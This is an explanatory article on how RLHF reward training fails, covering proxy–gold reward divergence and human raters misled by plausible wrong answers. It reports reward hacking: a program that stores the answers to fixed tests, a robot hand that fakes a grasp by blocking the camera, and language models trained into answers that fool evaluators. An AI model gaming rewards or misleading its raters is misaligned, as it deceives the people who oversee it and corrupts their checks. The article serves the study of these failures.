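# Proxy–gold divergence and misled human raters: two accounts of how reward training fails

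## What is being rewarded, and what can go wrong?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but people can usually tell a better answer from a worse one. Raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their comparisons, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly.

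That procedure uses the predicted score as a substitute for the judgments raters would give, and those judgments as a substitute for the quality of the answer. Either substitution can fail once training relies on it, and researchers have studied the two failures separately. The first account measures how far the predicted score drifts from the judgments it is meant to predict, usually in experiments where a fixed "gold" model replaces the raters. In the second, raters approve wrong answers that look right, and training makes such answers more common.

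### From comparisons to a trained policy

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked through the whole sequence on a small task, summarizing Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They began with a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries. They showed hired raters two summaries of the same post and asked which was better, collecting 64,832 comparisons in all.

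The next step is the reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single number r. For each pair in which a rater preferred summary a to summary b, the fitting procedure tries to make this loss small:

loss = −log σ(r(a) − r(b))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss shrinks as the preferred summary's score rises relative to the other's, so the difference r(a) − r(b) comes to estimate the log odds that a rater would choose a. Because the formula uses only differences, adding ten to every score would leave the loss unchanged. This matters later, when scores have to be put on a common scale.

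The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy (a probability distribution over possible answers), writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more probable. The economic reason for using a reward model is that no rater has to take part in this step. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly to keep the policy's output varied and partly to keep its summaries close to the kind the reward model had seen. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and repeat the process.

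### Three scores for one answer

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The model's program sorts the list and returns the next-to-last entry. A rater with ten minutes tries [1, 2, 3] and gets 2, tries [5, 9, 7] and gets 7, and approves the program. But on [4, 9, 9] it returns 9, when the right answer is 4.

True quality (T) is how good an answer is by the standard the developer intends. Here the standard is correctness, which the program fails, so T = 0. Rater approval (H) is the score a person gives under ordinary conditions of time and information, and this rater gave H = 1. Proxy reward (P) is the score that training tries to raise, and it usually comes from a reward model. A reward model fitted to many raters who check programs this way will probably also score the program highly, so we assume P = 1.

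The example follows a real experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which calls the same three quantities R*, R-human and R-train. Before training a code-writing model, the researchers ran a pilot study of how their raters, students with Python experience, checked programs. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept the inputs simple. There were too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so Wen and colleagues gave the training reward to any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. For T, they required a program to pass every test, 34 on average.

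Passing 34 tests is still only a measurement of correctness, since a program could fail a thirty-fifth, but a wrong program is much less likely to pass 34 tests than two. When there is no test suite, Wen and colleagues treat T as the judgment of experts working without a time limit, often several per question. This costs too much for training at any scale, so T is the quantity developers can observe least often, even though it is the one everyone cares about.

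### Goodhart's law and the amount of optimization

The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, where a bank facing a rule about one kind of asset can invent another kind. McIntyre (2000) recounts that Marilyn Strathern, following Keith Hoskin, later gave the law its best-known and more general wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

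*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the main gold-model study, opens with this adage and applies it to reward models. Wen and colleagues apply it to human approval. Both uses are legitimate because P is a measure of H, H is a measure of T, and RLHF turns both measures into targets, P directly and H through P. The adage therefore doesn't establish which measure goes bad, or how quickly. Training against a proxy often helps for a while before it does harm. Overoptimization means training past that point, so far that the thing the proxy stands for stops rising or starts to fall. To locate the point, researchers need a unit for the amount of optimization.

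The usual unit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and the initial policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)] over answers y drawn from π

With natural logarithms, divergence is measured in nats. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero, and a policy whose answers are each about 2.7 times as probable as they were before training has a divergence of one nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of drawing answers from the initial policy until one lands in some chosen set. The divergence of the result is minus the log of the set's probability. If that probability is one in sixteen, the divergence is log 16, or about 2.77 nats.

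The simplest way to apply such pressure involves no training. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence has a formula:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

Each answer has a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the initial policy's answers that the proxy scores lower. This rank is uniform for an ordinary draw and has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ for the best of n draws. The divergence is therefore log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence equals log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. The divergence grows slowly with n, reaching 5.2 nats at n = 512 and 10 nats only at about 60,000 samples per answer. Developers who want more optimization pressure than that use reinforcement learning.

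Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula for best-of-n KL is only an upper bound, although much of the literature had claimed it was exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so its true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close for long free-form answers, where the same text is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL to compare amounts of optimization across the two methods. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without adding optimization pressure.

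### Two gaps and two accounts

What a developer would like to know is how far the training score overstates true quality. That difference splits in two:

P − T = (P − H) + (H − T)

This equation holds trivially because H cancels, but it shows where an overstatement comes from. P − H is the amount by which the proxy overstates what raters would say. If a gold model G replaces the raters, this term becomes P − G, the proxy–gold gap, which gold-model experiments measure. H − T, the rater–truth gap, is the amount by which raters overstate true quality.

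Three wrong programs for the second-largest-number task show how the terms can combine. Let P be 1 when a program passes two fixed tests, and suppose the rater reads the code and tries a few inputs of her own.

| Program | T | H | P | P − H | H − T | P − T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the list, returns the next-to-last entry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stores the answers to the two fixed tests and does nothing else | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
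| Fails one fixed test, works on everything the rater tries | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The sorting program and the program that stores answers earn the same undeserved reward, but a reader who glances at the code will spot the problem only in the second. The last row shows that totals can mislead, because P and T agree exactly there even though the rater is wrong.

Outside such toy cases, the subtraction needs care because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Gao and colleagues shift every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averages zero. The gap therefore starts at zero by convention, and only its changes during training are informative.

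The proxy-divergence account puts the failure in P − H. Raters compare a limited range of answers, training pushes the policy towards answers unlike those, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. Stiennon and colleagues observed this failure with human raters two years before the gold-model work. They trained a series of policies under weaker and weaker penalties and asked raters to judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse even as the reward model predicted further improvement. By the end, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. They also identified one source of error. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, so a policy could raise its score with padding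 that people did not want.

There are good reasons to accept this account. The failure is common, anyone who reads the output can see it, and developers can try to reduce it by collecting more comparisons, using larger reward models, gathering fresh labels, or stopping training sooner. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert even calls the problem unavoidable, because the reward signal is itself a learned model.

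The misled-rater account places the failure in H − T. Even if the reward model predicts raters perfectly, training can go wrong because the raters make mistakes. Raters short of time take shortcuts and miss subtle errors. They also approve flawed answers that are assertive, long-winded or in agreement with the user, according to earlier studies cited by Wen and colleagues. A reward model fitted to those approvals rewards the same features, and the policy then produces more of them. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help, because it makes the reward model better at predicting the raters' mistakes.

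Wen and colleagues argue that this is the more harmful failure, because people can't reject a bad answer if they don't recognize that it's bad. Developers who spot-check their own model can be misled in the same way. But Wen and colleagues also grant that this failure is harder to produce. The policy trains on P and never observes H, so for this failure to occur, an answer that raises P must also convince people. Whether that happens under ordinary training has to be tested, since reasoning about incentives can't settle it.

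The two accounts are compatible, because both failures can occur in one training run. Early on, the policy's answers resemble those that raters compared, so P follows H fairly closely. The gains may come partly from real improvement and partly from errors that raters miss. With more optimization, the policy moves on to answers that raters would reject if asked. P keeps rising and H starts to fall, but T may have stopped improving long before. A developer who plots only P and H would think the trouble began when H started to fall.

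### The robot hand

Both failures appeared in the same 2017 project, in which OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of short video clips. A gap opened between P and H when the human feedback stopped too early. DeepMind (2017) described how the agent went on exploring situations that nobody had judged, and the reward predictor overestimated their value. In one ball game, the agent settled into hitting the ball back and forth instead of trying to win the point.

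OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was trained to grasp an object while human evaluators watched. It instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. The reward predictor correctly predicted the evaluators' judgment, since they did think this was a grasp. To fix the problem, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. In the terms of the identity, this brought H closer to T without changing how P was fitted.

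There was an early hint of the same problem with language models. Stiennon and colleagues recall an earlier summarization project that produced summaries its raters thought were good but its researchers thought were fairly poor. They responded with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and constant monitoring, until raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another (73%). This suggests that raters were applying the researchers' standard. Agreement can't reveal errors that both groups miss, though such errors are harder to hide in a 48-token summary of a Reddit post.

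The worry about misled raters is older than the gold-model experiments, and the people who ran those experiments knew of it. Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between labels and what people actually intend as the main limitation of their work, and cite the robot hand in a footnote. OpenAI acknowledges in one sentence of its post on Goodhart's law that human preferences can fail to measure what matters, then sets the issue aside. Setting it aside is a normal way to get a clean measurement, and they got a good one. Did measuring the proxy–gold gap nevertheless cause the rater–truth gap to be overlooked? How strong is the evidence that training on human feedback widens the rater–truth gap?

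## What did the gold-model experiments find?

Stiennon and colleagues had shown with human raters that heavy training makes summaries worse while the reward model predicts improvement. But they tested only a handful of policies on one task, so developers couldn't use the results to work out how far to train with a reward model of a given size, or one trained on a given number of comparisons. OpenAI had only a rule of thumb that, in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could usually go about 10 nats from the starting policy before the true objective began to fall.

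Gao and colleagues left human raters out of their experiment because replacing the rule of thumb with a curve would have taken a great many human labels. They explain that a preference probability takes many labels to estimate accurately, the effects are small, and fitting a curve requires many such estimates. For example, if raters prefer one policy's answers 52% of the time, estimating that figure with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons. Ten points on a curve for each of eight reward models would take 200,000 comparisons, about three times as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected for their reward model.

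### A reward model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues started from an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, built for InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions), and defined its scores as the ground truth. The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the researchers always labeled the answer with the higher score from this gold model, G, as better. They made 100,000 such comparisons, held back 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the remaining 90,000. After optimizing a policy against a proxy, they could use G to score any of the policy's answers with almost no effort.

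The rest of the procedure resembles ordinary RLHF. The prompts were instructions covering a broad range of tasks. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in the main runs and had already learned to imitate human demonstrations. The researchers optimized it against the proxy using either best-of-n sampling or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They rescaled the gold scores to unit variance, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

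The setup is simpler than real human feedback in at least two ways. First, G's labels are consistent, whereas human raters often disagree. Gao and colleagues tried sampling labels according to G's confidence, got noisier results, and went back to deterministic labels. Second, the proxies and G are all GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models could keep the findings from applying to people.

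### Two curves and their peaks

Write d for √KL and R for the average gold score. The curves that fitted the data best were:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are positive numbers fitted to each experiment. In the best-of-n formula, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β sets how soon it turns down. Gao and colleagues also connect the two coefficients to different kinds of Goodhart failure. They found both formulas by trying alternatives on their data, not by deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, because its slope becomes infinite there. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the resulting curve extrapolated much worse.

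Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the peak's position, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats.

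| Answers sampled (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 1.20 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

The gold-score curve is very flat near its peak. Going from 150 samples to 22,000 takes about 150 times as much computation and yields the same gold score, while the proxy score would typically still be rising. Erasing the whole improvement in gold score would take more samples than anyone will ever draw for one answer.

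The coefficients don't transfer between the two formulas. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at d ≈ 55, or roughly 3,000 nats. Setting α = 1 and β = 0.5 gives a more realistic illustration, with a peak gold score of about 1.36 at d ≈ 2.7, or 7.4 nats.

Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula by trial and error, using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), so it needed testing on new data. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the results followed the predicted curve. Predictions made before the data are rare in work of this kind. The extrapolation was fairly short, though, because the formula depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence, which rose only from about 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they ran a weaker test, fitting the curve to the early part of each run and checking it against the rest.

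The proxy's own scores were harder to predict. They seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fitted badly, and extrapolations came out too low. A developer can therefore forecast where the gold score will peak more reliably than how large the gap P − G will be at that point.

The smooth curves are also averages over many prompts. For a single prompt, the gold score can rise and fall sharply as the number of samples grows. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a proxy with 12 million parameters ranks answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a gold score of −0.34. By 30,000 samples, the top answer was a pothole, with a gold score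 of 0.55, slightly above the sponge's.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α was the same for every size and only β fell as the proxies grew. The peak depends exponentially on 1/β, so a small fall in β has a large effect. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the illustrative peak from 7.4 nats to about 20 and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

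More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. To pass the threshold, the proxies needed new comparisons, not just more training steps. A reward model that guesses has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the average loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Gold scores followed the same pattern. Larger proxies improved faster beyond the threshold but didn't cross it much earlier, a result that Gao and colleagues say contradicts some of their other internal findings.

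Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. This was surprising, because one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues describe this part of the work as brief.

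The result most relevant to ordinary practice concerns the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, as stopping the run early would have done, but it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. It did raise the proxy score at that distance, so the proxy overstated quality by more. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding could be sensitive to their training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

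### How much does more data buy?

Gao and colleagues could describe how the coefficients vary with the size of the proxy, but could not cleanly describe how they vary with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) took up the effect of data in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asking how much improvement a dataset of M comparisons can support and how large a KL budget K a developer should allow for it.

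Their theory treats the problem as picking one answer from a large pool whose gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Two things limit the gain over an average pick. First there is the budget, since a policy that may move only K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), however much it knows about the scores. The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and they carry no information about any answer outside that group, so picking an outsider gains nothing on average. A policy can do no better than find the best answer in the group, and the best of m draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Together these give an upper bound:

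gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of answers relevant to a new prompt, a stand-in for how well old comparisons carry over. Aouad and colleagues also prove that the same rate of growth can be achieved by taking about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair among them. For large budgets, the gain from this method is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. Ignoring constants, the gain grows as √min(log M, K).

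This implies that the KL budget should grow with log M. A smaller budget misses some of the available improvement, and raising the budget further doesn't help because the data contain no more information to use. In the proof, the excess does no harm because the proxy is the expected gold score given the comparisons, so letting a policy that maximizes it move further can't lower that expected score. The theory therefore accounts for the rise in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured and limits its size, but the later fall must come from reward models that are worse than this ideal.

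When data is the limit, improvement grows with the square root of the logarithm of the effective dataset size, so adding data helps only slowly. If p is 1 and a developer goes from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000, the logarithm rises from 10.3 to 12.6. The square root of that ratio is 1.11, so ten times the data yields about 11% more improvement. If only one answer in a hundred is relevant to a new prompt, the increase is about 18%, because the effective dataset is smaller and the logarithm rises by a larger proportion. With p at 1, doubling the improvement available from 30,000 comparisons would take 30,000⁴ comparisons, nearly a billion billion.

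Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction by repeating the gold-model experiment with current open models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users, sampled 600 answers to each from a fixed policy and paired them off, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on training sets ranging from 600 comparisons to all 300,000. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, used each proxy to pick the best of n, and recorded the highest gold score it reached at any n.

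For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Replacing √(log M) with √M reduced this to 80.3%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. These results rule out improvement that keeps pace with data, or even with its square root. The evidence for the exact form is weaker, because a curve in log M explained 99.0% and was not significantly different from the √(log M) curve. For the larger proxies, √(log M) did better on the significance test, by small margins.

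Aouad and colleagues also tested noisier labels. They picked each winner at random, with probabilities based on the difference in gold scores. This changed 33.6% of the labels, but the fits for the two smaller proxies stayed between 94.7% and 96.3%. The results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled answers toward high proxy scores and approximates the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The gold scores for individual prompts weren't bell curves (all four that they plotted were skewed), so the law seems to hold even when its assumptions are violated to some degree.

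These experiments test only part of the law. Aouad and colleagues picked the best n for each proxy, so they checked how the peak grows with M but left the predicted trade-off between M and K largely untested. Every increase in M also added new prompts, at a fixed 300 comparisons per prompt, so we can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied ones. Larger datasets also meant more training steps. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the proxy with the smallest dataset received only one update. The earlier finding that repeated passes don't help makes this less worrying, but it comes from older and mostly much smaller models. Aouad and colleagues trained no policy and used no human labels, and they list both as future work. The 11% is calculated from the theory, and the fitted constant a would change it in an actual experiment.

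### Other optimizers and other proxies

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is an alternative to training with a separate reward model and PPO. It adjusts the policy directly so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more probable relative to the other. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* and also found that quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

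In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied a newer kind of proxy. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers and writes down which is better, instead of returning a score. They trained one with 32 billion parameters on Reddit votes to serve as the gold judge for short stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on its verdicts. These smaller judges supplied the preferences for an online version of DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare.

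Some judges gave a verdict immediately and others reasoned first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the immediate judges trained the policy that the gold judge rated higher. The average difference at the peak was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two in three chess games. A single judge could also train a worse policy after becoming more accurate. One reasoning judge trained a stronger policy at 79.2% agreement than a later version of it did at 82.3%.

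Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. If that held generally, a developer could choose a reward model by its test accuracy. The results of Raychev and colleagues count against doing so, but their two groups of judges differed in training method as well as in reasoning, so the results can't establish the cause.

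*Chasing the Tail* (2025) offers a plausible explanation for why a proxy's accuracy on a fixed set can mislead. Its theoretical analysis varies where the proxy's errors fall. When they fall among the best answers, the policy looks acceptable at small KL, but its win rate collapses as KL grows. Optimization concentrates on the answers the proxy ranks highest, so an error there does far more harm than the same error among mediocre answers, even though overall accuracy counts the two equally.

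Raychev and colleagues also found, in agreement with earlier work, that larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. But the conclusions depend heavily on the gold judge. In one setting, when the gold judge rated a policy highest, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. And when a second, larger judge compared stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those from immediate-verdict training in 42 of 80 cases, which is compatible with no difference.

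### Does the curve have to bend?

Gao and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell with particular proxies, but a new proxy may behave differently and has to be measured. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it says that their work "proves Goodhart's law". *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so best-of-n sampling with it never lowers the expected true reward. The same paper describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that select among answers, which allows for four patterns in the true reward: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

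A more precise answer is available for small amounts of optimization, and it comes from work with human ratings. In a summary of their paper, Gao and colleagues had said they suspected deeper theoretical reasons behind their formulas. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derived one such reason. They consider exponential tilting from a fixed set of answers and show that, as long as the KL is small, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

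gain ≈ A√KL + B·KL

This is the best-of-n formula with A replacing α and −B replacing β. The coefficient A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings times the standard deviation σ of the human ratings. The first term is therefore the correlation multiplied by σ√(2·KL), which is the same expression as the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived for a policy with perfect knowledge. A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 initially delivers half the largest gain any proxy could. B depends on how the proxy and the ratings vary together away from the average, and it can be positive, in which case the gain initially grows faster than the square root of KL.

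Because A and B can be estimated before any optimization, Choi and colleagues could test the formula as a forecast. They used existing datasets in which several people had rated the same summaries, translations or stories. In most tests, one rater's scores served as the proxy and the other raters' scores as the standard; in one set, GPT-4o was the proxy. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the human-rated gain on the other 70%. The two-term formula had smaller errors than a forecast using A alone.

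However, Choi and colleagues checked their forecasts only over a very narrow range, up to 0.10 nats. Choosing the better of two answers already gives a distance of about 0.19 nats by the standard formula. Their derivation does not cover the distances at which the gold-model curves peak. When they trained a policy with DPO, the gain, as scored by a reward model, was about half of what ideal tilting would have given at the same distance.

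### A shared yardstick

The gold-model method has been useful to most researchers mainly because it lets them compare reward models. They can fit two reward models to the same gold labels, optimize against each, and see which gives the higher peak gold score and how much KL divergence it takes to get there. Unlike a test with human raters, this one needs only computation to produce the labels, and another group with the same gold model can repeat it exactly.

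The test has become routine in papers that propose new ways to train reward models. *APLOT* (2025), for instance, evaluates its training method with a gold model of 27 billion parameters. Proxies are trained on 40,000 comparisons and then choose the best of n answers to each of 300 new prompts, with n rising to about 400, a distance of 5 nats. The gold score for the new method rose over the whole range. This suggests that the proxy tracks the gold model under moderate pressure, but Gao and colleagues covered twice that distance, and the score could begin to decline beyond 5 nats. The paper also treats the average gold score as the "true quality" of the selected answers, although it measures only how highly one particular reward model rates them.

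## Is overoptimization just statistical error?

A proxy fitted to a limited number of comparisons will score some answers too high and others too low by chance. Picking the highest-scoring answer favors good answers, but also overrated ones. If this explains the whole gap between proxy and gold scores, overoptimization is an ordinary sampling problem. Developers could reduce it with more data and allow for the rest in their forecasts.

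### Gold plus noise

Suppose the proxy score P equals the gold score G plus random noise Z that is independent of G. Gao and colleagues show that if both are normally distributed, the average gold score among answers with proxy score p is

E[G | P = p] = E[G] + (p − E[G] − E[Z]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z))

The final fraction is the share of the proxy gain that is real. If the noise variance is a quarter of the gold variance, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 80%. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will be 1.6 points above average on the gold model, and the other 0.4 is noise.

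The 20% shortfall overstates the loss, because it is measured against the inflated gain in P. In this example the correlation between P and G is about 0.89, so a policy optimized against P gets about 89% of the gain in G that a perfect proxy would give at the same KL divergence.

The inflation is also easy to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests using Bayes' rule, which here means multiplying every above-average gain by 0.8. If the noise is equally large for every answer, the developer still picks the same answer but expects less from it. The ranking can change when some answers have noisier scores than others. For example, an answer that scores 3 points above average, with noise variance three times the gold variance, has an expected gain of 0.75. The developer should prefer an answer that scores 2 points above average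 with the smaller noise of the first example, because its expected gain is 1.6.

Recent evidence fits this account quite well. Aouad and colleagues conclude from their experiments that reward optimization resembles choosing among independent Gaussian values using noisy comparisons. Their theory also shows how the effect of random labeling errors disappears. If every pair of answers in a group is compared once and the answers are ranked by the share of comparisons they win, the expected gap in gold score between the top-ranked answer and the best one shrinks to zero as the group grows.

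### Noise of this kind can't make the curve fall

The fraction in the formula is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Noise can make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it can't make the gold score fall. The gold score did fall in the experiments, so Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise breaks their assumptions or something other than noise contributed to the fall.

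Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (a different group from the Wen and colleagues who studied misled raters), tested the noise-only prediction more directly. If noise is the only problem, a proxy's accuracy on pairs of answers determines what share of its predicted gain is real. In the example above, the proxy would agree with the gold model on about 85% of pairs, and 80% of its predicted gain would be real. They trained ten reward models on the same data, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each, and then used each model in turn as the gold standard for the other nine.

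Accuracy predicted the results to some extent, but the noise-only theory couldn't explain some outliers. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score hardly dropped when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but it declined noticeably for nearly every proxy when the gold model was trained with 15% of the labels flipped. Wen, Lou and colleagues attribute the difference to more complex Goodhart effects. The difference also suggests that random label errors become systematic, because a reward model has to fit them with some function of the text and may then misjudge particular kinds of answers.

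### Rare but enormous errors

The noise may be independent of quality but not normally distributed. Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens under other distributions.

With normal noise, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found only a very weak Goodhart effect. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected candidates falls slowly toward zero, because they have similar scores and differ mostly by luck, but their average quality keeps rising. When the goal can only lie between 0 and 1 and the noise is exponential, quality rises and then levels off.

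With power-law noise, which makes huge errors much more common, quality instead rises, then drops sharply, and ends up back at the average for unselected candidates. An extremely high score almost always comes from an enormous error. Quality can add at most one point to the score, so it barely affects which candidates score highest.

The tails of the error distribution therefore matter more than the measure's correlation with the true goal. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough rule that selecting fewer than the top 49% of candidates may do harm when the correlation is 0.9. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The proxy in the 80% example also has a correlation of almost 0.9, but its noise is normal, so stricter selection never hurts.

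A KL limit may not help either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy scores and almost no KL divergence while being no better than the starting policy. (A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.)

For example, suppose the starting policy's chance of writing an answer that scores above t is 1/t³. A new policy raises the share of answers scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy score rises by about 1.5, or 1.7 standard deviations, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats from the starting policy. If scores were normal, that much KL could raise the average by at most 0.16 standard deviations. Raising the share of answers scoring above 1,000,000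 to one in a million gives the same rise with less than 0.00003 nats. If the enormous scores are due to errors, neither change improves the answers.

To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They also scored 16,000 chatbot-generated sequences with the larger model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The best ones were so improbable that using one of them 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are only indirect evidence about the errors, but light-tailed scores would be unusual if the errors had heavy tails.

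### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty eventually makes true quality as high as one likes. Such errors wouldn't explain why the gold score fell in the earlier experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there weren't independent of quality. Optimizing toward high-error answers may produce features that raise the proxy score and lower the gold score. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's models may have had them all along.

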